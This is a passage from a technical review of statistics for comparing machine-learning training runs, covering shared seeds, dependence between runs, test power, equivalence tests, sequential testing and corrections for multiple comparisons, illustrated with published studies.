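### Do shared seeds produce correlated scores?

The strongest correlations come from a simulated economy. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) used a simulator in which a government learns a tax policy while 100 households learn how much to work and save. It compared economies with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds for each of three government objectives. Across seeds, the correlation between results with and without the basic income was 0.92 to 0.99 for output and 0.68 to 0.96 for the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality.

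The table shows how this changed the confidence intervals when the government aimed for both high output and low inequality. Both columns are calculated from the same 44 runs, but the last one is calculated without using the pairs.

| Outcome | Effect of basic income | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality (Gini) | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
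| Income inequality (Gini) | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (× 10⁵) | −0.94 | −3.14 to 1.26 | −23.05 to 21.17 |

Sharma shows that, with equal spreads, paired runs give the same precision as 1/(1 − *r*) times as many independent runs, where *r* is the correlation between paired results. For wealth inequality, the correlation is 0.963, so 44 paired runs are as precise as about 1,200 independent runs. He suggests the correlation may be high because learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, determined largely by the seed, and adding the basic income then changes the policy only within that regime. In support, he found that for output-related results, policies learned from the same seed typically differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds.

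Pairing halves the t-test's degrees of freedom even when the correlation is zero, so Sharma's statement that pairing loses nothing in that case is true only of the variance. The lost degrees of freedom matter little with 22 pairs but a great deal with three.

It is unclear how far his result carries over to ordinary training. A seed in his simulator also controls the starting conditions and random shocks of the economy, which affect both versions alike. In image or text classification, a seed usually controls only the initial weights, the data order and similar details. Knopov and Shvai report correlations between the scores of matched runs for several such comparisons:

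| Comparison | What the pairs share | Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, two optimisers | Seed | 10 | −0.23 |
| Image classifier, two activation functions | Seed | 10 | −0.44 |
| SST-2, two learning rates | Pretrained model | 25 | 0.48 |
| SST-2, one or two million pretraining steps | Pretraining seed | 5 | −0.43 |
| MNLI, one or two million pretraining steps | Pretraining seed | 5 | −0.51 |
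| RTE, one or two million pretraining steps | Pretraining seed | 5 | 0.80 |

To differ significantly from zero, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in absolute value with five pairs, or about 0.63 with ten. Only the correlation of 0.48 is significant. In that comparison, both runs in a pair fine-tuned the same pretrained model, which links them much more strongly than a shared seed does. For the image classifiers, the evidence is consistent with a correlation of zero or below, in which case pairing does not help. Knopov and Shvai calculate that if the negative correlations were real, showing that the two optimisers are equivalent to within one point would take 36 matched runs in total, compared with 28 independent ones.

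Their main case study compared two ways of training a classifier that can also flag unfamiliar images, each with seeds 42 and 123. The scores that models from different methods gave to the same test images had a correlation of 0.878 when the models shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not. The models thus largely agreed about the images, and sharing a seed made no visible difference. These correlations are across images, so they do not directly measure *r*, the correlation between the overall scores of paired runs, and two seeds are too few to estimate *r*.

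Researchers often assume that seed noise cancels without checking. Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, trained hand detectors for a workplace safety system on real photographs, on AI-edited copies of them, or on both. They ran paired t-tests on three matched seeds, on the grounds that the noise from a seed "cancels out in the difference". Their published figures allow a rough check, using a detection score that runs from 0 to 100:

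- Training on real photographs and training on edited copies used the same schedule, the same number of images and the same starting weights. The scores had standard deviations of 3.6 and 4.2 points, but the paired differences had one of only about 1.3. Independent runs would give about 5.5, so most of the noise did cancel.
- The two-stage schedule trained on twice as many images for up to three times as long, then continued on real photographs. Its differences from the real-only runs had a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. That is no improvement on the 3.6 points of the real-only runs alone, so pairing removed little or nothing.

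One would expect this pattern if a seed has the same effect only when the schedules match, but three pairs are weak evidence. The first comparison implies a correlation of about 0.95, and three pairs of independent, normally distributed scores would show a correlation at least that high one time in ten.

A safer way to create pairs is to share the training data itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether two checkpoints of a language model respond differently to random rewards. In each of 16 pairs, both checkpoints learned from the same stored responses with the same rewards, and the small set of added weights being trained started from identical values, so the pairing did not depend on how a script uses its seed.

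The experimental design should determine whether the test is paired or unpaired. With only a handful of pairs, the measured correlation is too imprecise to base the choice on, and picking whichever test gives the lower p-value raises the false-positive rate. If the approaches share seeds, the paired t-test is valid even if sharing them does not make the results correlated. A researcher who expects no benefit from pairing can give the two approaches different seeds, which makes Welch's test valid and keeps the extra degrees of freedom.

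### Probable correlation in a simulation study

Unnoticed correlation may explain a strange result in the simulations of Ulmer and colleagues. They drew both groups of scores from a mixture of two normal distributions and applied one-sided tests at a nominal 5%. The table gives the false-positive rates:

| Runs per side | Student's t-test | Rank-sum | Signed-rank | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
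| 5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

With 20 runs per side, the rank-sum test rejected only 5 times in 1,000 simulations, instead of the expected 50 or so. The unusual shape of the mixture cannot explain this, because it does not affect the test's false-positive rate when the samples are independent.

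Positive correlation between the two groups would produce this pattern. The t-test and the rank-sum test ignore pairs and would become conservative, while the signed-rank test would keep its level. The permutation test would also keep its level if it swaps scores within pairs. Its rejection rate of 2.8% with five runs suggests that it does, because a one-sided test of that kind rejects in 1 of 32 cases, or 3.1%. For a one-sided t-test, a rejection rate of 0.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57.

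The simulations with a real difference also suggest that the two groups were correlated. For two-peaked scores with 20 runs per side, the t-test detected the difference in 35% of cases and the rank-sum test in 33%, compared with 72% for the signed-rank test and 80% for the permutation test. For normal scores, the t-test and the signed-rank test had almost equal power, at 27% and 25%. The correlation is still an inference, because Ulmer and colleagues describe the groups only as samples from the same distribution. Until someone checks the code, these figures should not count as evidence that unpaired tests are conservative for two-peaked scores.

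### A paired test that could not reject

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a cautious procedure for researchers who can do only a few runs. They train the old and new versions with the same three seeds and calculate the difference for each seed. They may claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the mean difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05. The sign-flip test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

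Like the signed-rank test, the sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, so the procedure could not have declared an improvement of any size. (Some of the reported values are 0.24 because Du sampled sign patterns at random instead of listing all eight.) Here are the results for six real changes to the training of image and text classifiers:

| Dataset and change | Mean gain (points) | Sign-flip p | Welch p |
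|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 1.82 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, small | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, medium | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, small | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, medium | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

Du calls the Welch results for AG News, a collection of news headlines, optimistic and describes the paired procedure's strictness as a deliberate safeguard. But the table does not show that the Welch results are wrong, because a test that never rejects the null hypothesis will conflict with every significant result, whether or not that result is correct. The changes were real, all three seeds favoured the new version on AG News, and the true gains are unknown.

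Du also included a "no-improvement" check, meant to measure false positives, in which the old and new versions used the same code and the same seeds. Each pair was therefore the same run twice, so every difference was exactly zero and every p-value was 1.00. The check shows that the runs were reproducible, but with identical runs no test could have produced a false positive. The p-value of 1.00 from Welch's test suggests that the "unpaired" comparison also reused the same runs, since runs with new seeds would be very unlikely to have exactly equal averages.

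A useful check must leave some randomness unshared. For example, both versions could use the same initial weights and data order but different random numbers for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The true difference is zero, but the scores still vary within each pair.

Du expects the procedure to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but the sign-flip test needs at least six to reject at the 5% level. Relying on the bootstrap interval alone would be too lenient. With three differences, the interval runs roughly from the smallest to the largest, so it lies above zero whenever all three are positive. If the two versions are equally good, that happens about one time in eight.

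### Many runs from one pretrained model

Dependence between runs of the same approach causes a different problem. Researchers often pretrain a language model once and fine-tune it several times with new seeds. If the question is about pretraining, these runs are not independent, because they all share the strengths and weaknesses of one pretrained model.

Knopov and Shvai estimated the size of this effect in the MultiBERTs collection, which includes 125 fine-tuning runs per task, five for each of 25 pretrained models. The *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variance between runs that comes from the pretrained model, was 0.38 on both SST-2 and MNLI and 0.13 on RTE. Fine-tuning seeds thus accounted for more of the variance than pretraining seeds, but pretraining still had a considerable effect on SST-2 and MNLI.

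If each pretrained model contributes *k* runs, the average of all *N* runs has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right].$$

With *k* = 5 and ρ = 0.38, the factor in brackets is 2.52, so 125 runs are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Suppose a researcher compares two pretraining methods, each with many pretrained models and five runs per model, and treats all runs as independent. Welch's test then has a false-positive rate of about 22% instead of the nominal 5%. For ρ = 0.13, the rate is about 11%.

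The error is larger if each method has only one pretrained model. With five fine-tuning runs each, ρ = 0.38 and normal scores, Student's test finds a difference between two equally good pretraining methods 29% of the time, and Welch's test does so nearly as often. With 20 fine-tuning runs each, the rate is 58%. More fine-tuning runs make the test better at detecting a difference between the two pretrained models, but such a difference is only weak evidence that the methods differ. The rank tests fail for the same reason.

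A simple remedy is to average the fine-tuning scores of each pretrained model and apply the test to the averages, so that *n* is the number of pretrained models. Knopov and Shvai instead kept one fine-tuning run per pretrained model, which also gives independent scores but discards data. If both approaches start from the same set of pretrained models, as in a comparison of two fine-tuning methods, the averages form pairs and the paired t-test applies.

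Using a single pretrained model is legitimate when the claim concerns only that model. If two fine-tuning methods are applied to one checkpoint, with a separate seed for every run, the scores are independent for the purpose of testing which method works better on that checkpoint. Knopov and Shvai point out that this is a narrower question than which method works better on newly pretrained models.

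### Overlapping training sets

Many researchers vary the data as well as the seed. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide a dataset into ten parts and train ten times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. Any two of the training sets then share 8/9 of their examples. Another method draws a new random split into training and test data for each run, so both the training sets and the test sets overlap. The two learning approaches use the same splits, so their results can be paired. However, a paired t-test assumes that the pairs are independent of each other, and the overlapping data makes them dependent.

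In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998), Thomas Dietterich found that a paired t-test over repeated random splits had a false-positive rate so high that he advised against ever using it. The rate was moderately high with tenfold cross-validation. He proposed instead splitting the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other, so that the two training sets in each split share no examples. This test had an acceptable false-positive rate.

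Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio published a correction for random splits in 2003. Let ρ be the correlation between the differences from any two splits. The average of *J* differences has the variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*], but the sample variance *s*² estimates only σ²(1 − ρ), because it cannot detect what all splits have in common. The variance of the average is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)s^2$$

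on average, instead of the usual *s*²/*J*. The differences themselves cannot reveal ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of the data in the test set. This turns the expression into

$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2.$$

With 30 splits that use two thirds of the data for training, the correction raises the factor in brackets from 0.033 to 0.533, which makes the standard error four times as large. If the assumed ρ of one third is right, the uncorrected test has a false-positive rate of about 61% for normal differences, and adding splits raises that rate. In the corrected test, extra splits shrink only the first term, so the standard error never falls below a limit set by the dataset.

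Switching to the signed-rank test does not help, because the signs of the differences are no longer independent. Varying only the seed, with the training and test sets fixed, avoids the problem, but the conclusion then holds only for those data.

### Which sources of randomness to vary

Bouthillier and colleagues studied how many sources of randomness researchers should vary. As Ulmer and colleagues summarise their result, varying as many as possible between runs makes the estimate of an approach's true performance *more* precise. This sounds wrong, since more randomness makes the scores more spread out, but the variance formula for overlapping splits explains it. Suppose the data split accounts for 40% of the variance of a score and all other sources for 60%. With ten runs on one fixed split, the average has a variance of

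$$\sigma^2\left(0.4+\frac{0.6}{10}\right)=0.46\,\sigma^2.$$

If every run had its own independent split, the variance would be 0.1σ². Splits of one dataset overlap, so the actual reduction in variance is smaller. Runs on the fixed split look more consistent because the variance between them is only 0.6σ², but they all share the same unknown error.

In a comparison, part of that error cancels if the fixed split affects both approaches alike. The rest remains no matter how many runs the researcher adds. The paired design of Bouthillier and colleagues addresses both parts because every pair of runs gets a new split, data order and set of initial weights, and the two approaches within a pair share whatever they can. Ulmer and colleagues follow the same advice, except that they search for good settings only once and then keep them fixed to save computation. They vary as many of the other random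 elements as possible.

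## How many runs each test needs

A test with a correct false-positive rate can still miss most real improvements. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. It depends on the number of runs, the nominal level and the *effect size*, which is the difference between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation between runs. An improvement of 0.25 points has an effect size of 1 if the standard deviation is 0.25 points, but only 0.1 if it is 2.5 points.

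### One power calculation

Suppose approach A is truly better than B by 0.25 points, and the scores of both have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A researcher trains each approach ten times. The standard error of the gap between the averages is

$$0.25\sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} = 0.112,$$

so the gap is 2.24 standard errors on average. With 18 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 2.10. The gap exceeds it unless chance lowers the result by more than 0.14 standard errors, so the power is about 55%.

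For an effect size *d* and *n* runs per approach, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{power} \approx 1 - F_\nu\!\left(t_{\text{crit}} - d\sqrt{n/2}\right),$$

where *F*<sub>ν</sub> is the cumulative distribution function of the t-distribution. Colas and colleagues derive this approximation in their 2018 tutorial. It leaves out the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, and it is slightly too low with five runs.

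Researchers often aim for 80% power. With many runs, that takes about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

runs per approach, and using the t-distribution adds one or two more. An effect size of 1 needs about 17 runs and an effect size of 0.5 about 64, because halving the effect size quadruples the number of runs. For the English name tagger of Reimers and Gurevych, the gaps between single runs suggest a standard deviation of about 0.3 F1 points. Detecting an improvement of 0.1 points would then take about 140 runs per approach.

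Low power also makes significant results misleading. With five runs per approach, the gap between the two means must be at least 2.31 × √(2/5) = 1.46 sample standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect size is 1, every significant result overstates it by at least 46%.

### Power with normal scores

The 2019 guide by Colas and colleagues reports how often each test detected a true difference in 10,000 simulated experiments. These are the results for normally distributed scores with equal spread. A dash marks cases the guide omits because both tests already had over 95% power with fewer runs.

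| Runs per approach | Effect 0.5: Welch | Effect 0.5: rank-sum | Effect 1: Welch | Effect 1: rank-sum | Effect 2: Welch | Effect 2: rank-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 5 | 9% | 7% | 27% | 21% | 77% | 68% |
| 10 | 19% | 17% | 55% | 51% | 99% | 98% |
| 20 | 34% | 32% | 86% | 86% | – | – |
| 50 | 69% | 68% | – | – | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | 93% | – | – | – | – |

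Welch's test has a clear advantage at five runs, where the rank-sum test has few possible p-values, but the difference almost disappears by 20 runs. The paper's tables are a better guide than its text, where the recommended number of runs for an effect size of 0.5 is "more than 50" in one place and about 100 in another.

For independent runs, the signed-rank test has less power than either Welch's t-test or the rank-sum test. It needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the two-sided 5% level, and with six, one approach has to score higher in every pair. If scores are normally distributed and the effect size is 1, the better approach scores higher in 76% of random pairings, so the test detects the difference in about 0.76⁶ = 19% of experiments. The rank-sum test does slightly better with five runs per approach.

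### How the shape of the scores changes the ranking

In large samples, *relative efficiency* measures how a rank test compares with the t-test. It is the number of runs the t-test needs, divided by the number the rank test needs, to detect the same small shift with the same power. For the rank-sum test it equals

$$12\,\sigma^2\left(\int f(x)^2\,dx\right)^2,$$

where *f* is the density of the scores and σ their standard deviation. For normal scores this is 3/π, or 0.955, so the rank-sum test needs about 5% more runs than Welch's test. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1956 that the efficiency never falls below 0.864 when the two score distributions differ only by a shift. It has no upper limit. The integral is large when most scores crowd into a narrow range, and a few distant scores make σ large, so the rank-sum test gains most when a distribution has both features.

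For the signed-rank test, the formula uses the distribution of the differences within pairs. Pairing independent runs arbitrarily therefore wastes part of the advantage that ranks have for skewed scores:

| Score distribution | Rank-sum test | Signed-rank test, arbitrary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Normal | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Laplace (heavy tails) | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Exponential (skewed) | 3.00 | 1.50 |

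Colas and colleagues' simulations show the same reversal with realistic numbers of runs. In the skewed case, both approaches had the same log-normal distribution apart from the shift. In the two-peaked case, one approach had twice the standard deviation of the other.

| Scores | Effect size | Runs per approach | Welch | Rank-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, equal spread | 0.5 | 5 | 12% | 13% |
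| Skewed, equal spread | 0.5 | 20 | 40% | 63% |
| Skewed, equal spread | 1 | 20 | 86% | 98% |
| Two-peaked, unequal spread | 0.5 | 20 | 31% | 17% |
| Two-peaked, unequal spread | 0.5 | 50 | 69% | 33% |
| Two-peaked, unequal spread | 1 | 20 | 86% | 63% |

With skewed scores and an effect size of 0.5, Welch's test needed 40 runs to match the rank-sum test with 20. The two were about equal at five runs, so skew alone is a weak reason to choose a rank test for a very small experiment.

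The lower limit of 0.864 does not apply to the two-peaked case, because the distributions differ in spread as well as position. Most of the steadier approach's scores lie between the other's two peaks, so a small shift barely changes how often each approach scores higher in a random pair of runs. The rank-sum test therefore has low power, even though its false-positive rate is inflated in this setting.

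Colas and colleagues also shifted the scores of their two real reinforcement-learning algorithms. With 50 runs and an effect size of 0.5, the rank-sum test detected the shift in 86% of experiments and Welch's test in 72%. Part of the gap may be because they aligned medians for one test and means for the other.

### What researchers did in 2026

Many papers still use three to five runs, and whether that is enough depends on the size of the difference. Monea and colleagues base their headline results on single runs of language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They ran the three-seed Welch tests described earlier only on a 131-million-parameter version trained on half the usual data. In the closest comparison, a gap of 0.0153 with a t of 6.78 implies a standard deviation of about 0.0028 between runs and an effect size of about 5.5. Three runs give 80% power for an effect size of about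 3, so they were enough here. These small-model runs don't directly show how much results vary between runs of the larger models.

Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained each model with three seeds and reported the mean and sample standard deviation. One change to their model of ink droplets raised a clustering score from 0.063 ± 0.059 to 0.781 ± 0.049, a gap of about 13 standard deviations. No test is needed to see that. For smaller gaps in tables of this kind, a tempting rule is to count a difference as real if it is more than twice the pooled standard deviation *s<sub>p</sub>*. With three runs per approach, a difference of exactly that size has

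$$t = \frac{2s_p}{s_p\sqrt{2/3}} = 2.45$$

with four degrees of freedom. Identical approaches with normal scores exceed this in 7.0% of comparisons, so the rule is slightly too lenient. The 5% threshold would be 2.27 pooled standard deviations. The rule's false-positive rate is 18% with two runs, 1.3% with five and 0.03% with ten. It changes so much because the standard deviation between runs does not shrink as runs are added, whereas the standard error does. With many runs, the rule misses nearly every difference smaller than two standard deviations.

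In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) used the rank-sum test with five seeds. Their method trains vision models on difficult computer-generated scenes. They compared it with four baselines on four tasks, scoring each model by the largest error that an extensive search could find. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, all five runs of their method beat all five baseline runs, giving p = 0.0079.

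The three exceptions were on a task of estimating a surface's orientation. The new method's worst error averaged 27 degrees, compared with 37 to 43 for the three baselines, but the p-values were 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15. Four of its runs had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, and the fifth reached 44.

To estimate the power of this test, Nugent and Deng resampled the observed scores, scaled so that the baselines' errors were 1.5 times as large as their method's. The test detected the difference in 33% of simulated experiments with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These estimates use only five observed scores per method, so they depend heavily on the one bad run, but a replication with fifteen seeds supported them. The average worst error was again 27 degrees, two of the fifteen runs exceeded 40, and the largest p-value against any baseline was 0.0020.

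### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

Without the replication, a reader might have concluded that the new method was no better than the baselines on that task. A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the approaches are equally good or that the experiment had too few runs to show a difference. With an effect size of 1 and five runs per approach, Welch's test gives a non-significant result 73% of the time.

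To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to reject the hypothesis that the difference is large. The equivalence test described earlier does this when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ, where the margin δ is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The researcher has to set δ before the runs.

Knopov and Shvai applied the test to the two training methods in their case study of classifiers that flag unfamiliar images. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a random unfamiliar image a higher warning score than a random familiar one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (It is the rank-sum test's win probability θ, applied to images instead of runs.)

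With two runs each, the methods averaged 0.702 and 0.708, a difference within the margin of 0.01. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so either method could have been better by several times the margin. The equivalence test did not show that the methods were equivalent (p = 0.33). In a simulation of two equally good methods with the same spread between runs, the test showed equivalence only about 3% of the time with two runs per method.

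An equivalence test and a difference test can also both succeed. In another comparison, Knopov and Shvai found that two learning rates on the language task MNLI differed by 0.40 accuracy points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The difference is clearly above zero and below one point.

### How many runs an equivalence test needs

If the approaches are truly equal and their scores have standard deviation σ, Knopov and Shvai show that 80% power at the 5% level takes about

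$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2} = 17.1\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per approach. This is close to the 15.7σ²/δ² needed to detect a difference of size δ. For the AUROC comparison, σ was about 0.008, so a margin of 0.01 requires 11 runs by this formula and 12 after a correction for small samples. Other margins give:

| Margin (AUROC) | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
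|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 45 | 21 | 12 | 6 | 5 |

(The formula gives 4 for the widest margin, but Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs because it is unreliable below that.)

These counts assume the true difference is exactly zero. If it were 0.0056, the observed difference, twelve runs would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% power would require about 42 runs. Narrow margins are also impractical to test on some tasks. On the language task RTE, a margin of one accuracy point would require 636 runs per approach, and a margin of five points would require 27.

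Three seeds were enough for Monea and colleagues' equivalence test because their scores varied so little between runs. They showed that two of their alternative designs differed by less than 0.01 in prediction error (p = 0.0034), and the standard deviation between runs was less than a third of that 0.01 margin.

The rare failures that mislead Welch's test can also make an equivalence test declare two approaches equivalent far more often than it should.

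### Small pilots lead to undersized experiments

The run-count formulas require σ, which researchers usually have to estimate from a few early runs. In the AUROC comparison, the estimate came from two runs per method. Knopov and Shvai calculate that, given the uncertainty in this estimate, the required number of runs could be anywhere from 4 to several thousand.

They tested a larger pilot on their collection of 1,000 image classifiers. Each simulated experiment used five pilot runs per approach to estimate σ, put the estimate into the formula, and tested equivalence on new runs. The target was 80% power, but the experiments certified equivalence only 60% of the time with a margin of 1 accuracy point and 66% with a margin of 1.73 points. About two thirds of the pilots gave a run count that was too low. For the narrower margin, the median count was 24 runs per approach, when 33 were needed.

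Estimating the number of runs from a small pilot often gives too low a number, for two reasons. First, a variance estimate from a small sample falls below the true variance more than half the time. When scores are normal, this alone leads to too few runs in about 55% of pilots. Second, these scores have a long lower tail, and ten pilot runs have a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

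As a remedy, Knopov and Shvai tried replacing the pilot variance with the upper limit of its one-sided 80% confidence interval. For five pilot runs per approach, this multiplies the variance by 1.74 and raises the recommended number of runs by almost the same factor. The success rates rose to 78% and 80%. For the narrower margin, the average total number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 77 to 121. Planning a difference test from a small pilot carries the same risk, because the formula for that test uses the same estimate of σ.

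### Adding runs until the result is significant

A researcher who gets p = 0.08 with five runs per approach may train five more of each and test again. If the second test uses all ten runs and the same 0.05 threshold, the overall false-positive rate exceeds 5%, because either test could produce a significant result by chance. The table shows this rate when the researcher tests after each of several equal batches of runs, calculated for large samples. The last column gives a stricter threshold, published by Stuart Pocock in 1977, that keeps the overall rate at 5% if the researcher uses it at every test.

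| Number of tests | False-positive rate with p < 0.05 each time | Threshold for an overall rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.029 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.022 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 0.011 |

With no limit on the number of tests, the researcher would eventually find a significant difference between any two identical approaches.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. A *sequential design* instead fixes the number of tests, the runs before each test and the thresholds in advance, so the researcher can stop early if the difference is large. The O'Brien-Fleming design for two tests uses thresholds of about 0.005 for the first and 0.048 for the second, so it loses little power if the experiment runs to the end. However, a rank-sum test after five runs per approach can't reach the first threshold, because its smallest possible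 p-value is 0.0079. It can reach Pocock's threshold of 0.029.

These thresholds are approximate for small samples. Dividing 0.05 by the number of planned tests is slightly stricter but safe for any calibrated test. Nugent and Deng decided to run their replication after seeing the first result, so a cautious reader might require p < 0.025 in each study. Their replication easily meets that standard.

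### Choosing the test after seeing the scores

Running both Welch's test and the rank-sum test and reporting the smaller p-value also raises the false-positive rate above 5%. The increase is modest because the two tests usually agree. In large samples with equal numbers of runs, the rate is about 6.0% for normal scores and 7.3% for exponential ones. It rises further if the researcher tries different pairings for a signed-rank test or chooses a one-sided test after seeing which approach won. Choosing a one-sided test this way doubles the rate to 10% by itself.

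The choice of test could have changed the conclusion Nugent and Deng drew from their first results. With five seeds, their rank-sum test gave p = 0.056 against one baseline. Welch's test would have given about 0.03, based on the means and standard deviations they report. They kept the rank-sum test and trained more models, which produced much stronger evidence than switching tests would have.

### Comparing many approaches

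Ten independent comparisons between equally good approaches have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one significant result. If all ten compare one new approach with different baselines, the chance is lower, about 29% in large samples with normally distributed scores, because the comparisons share the new approach's runs.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5% but lowers the power of each comparison. With ten comparisons, each needs about 70% more runs to keep 80% power.

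Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer null hypotheses than Bonferroni. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that is not below its threshold. For p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three are significant, whereas Bonferroni compares all three with 0.017 and finds only the first significant.

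Neither correction could have given a significant result in Nugent and Deng's sixteen five-seed comparisons. Both require at least one p-value below 0.05/16 = 0.0031, and a rank-sum test with five runs per side cannot give a p-value below 0.0079. Six runs per side would have made a significant result possible. Their results are still very unlikely to be luck. If all sixteen null hypotheses were true, we would expect 0.13 comparisons with p = 0.0079, and they found 13. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead of the chance of any false positive, would count all 13 as significant.

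Comparing learning curves can involve hundreds of tests, one at each evaluation point. Colas and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how many of them must be significant. Suppose a researcher tests 100 points and claims a difference only if at least 50 are significant. With a threshold of 0.025 at each point, identical approaches produce 2.5 significant points on average. The chance of 50 or more is therefore at most 2.5/50 = 5%, however strongly neighbouring points depend on each other.

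Choosing the best variant during development causes the same problem, even if the paper reports only one comparison. Suppose a researcher tries ten variants that are all as good as the baseline, then tests the one with the highest average. In large samples with normal scores, that variant comes out significantly better than the baseline about 14% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected for a single variant chosen in advance. Retraining both the chosen variant and the baseline with new seeds, and testing only the new runs, brings the rate back to 2.5%.
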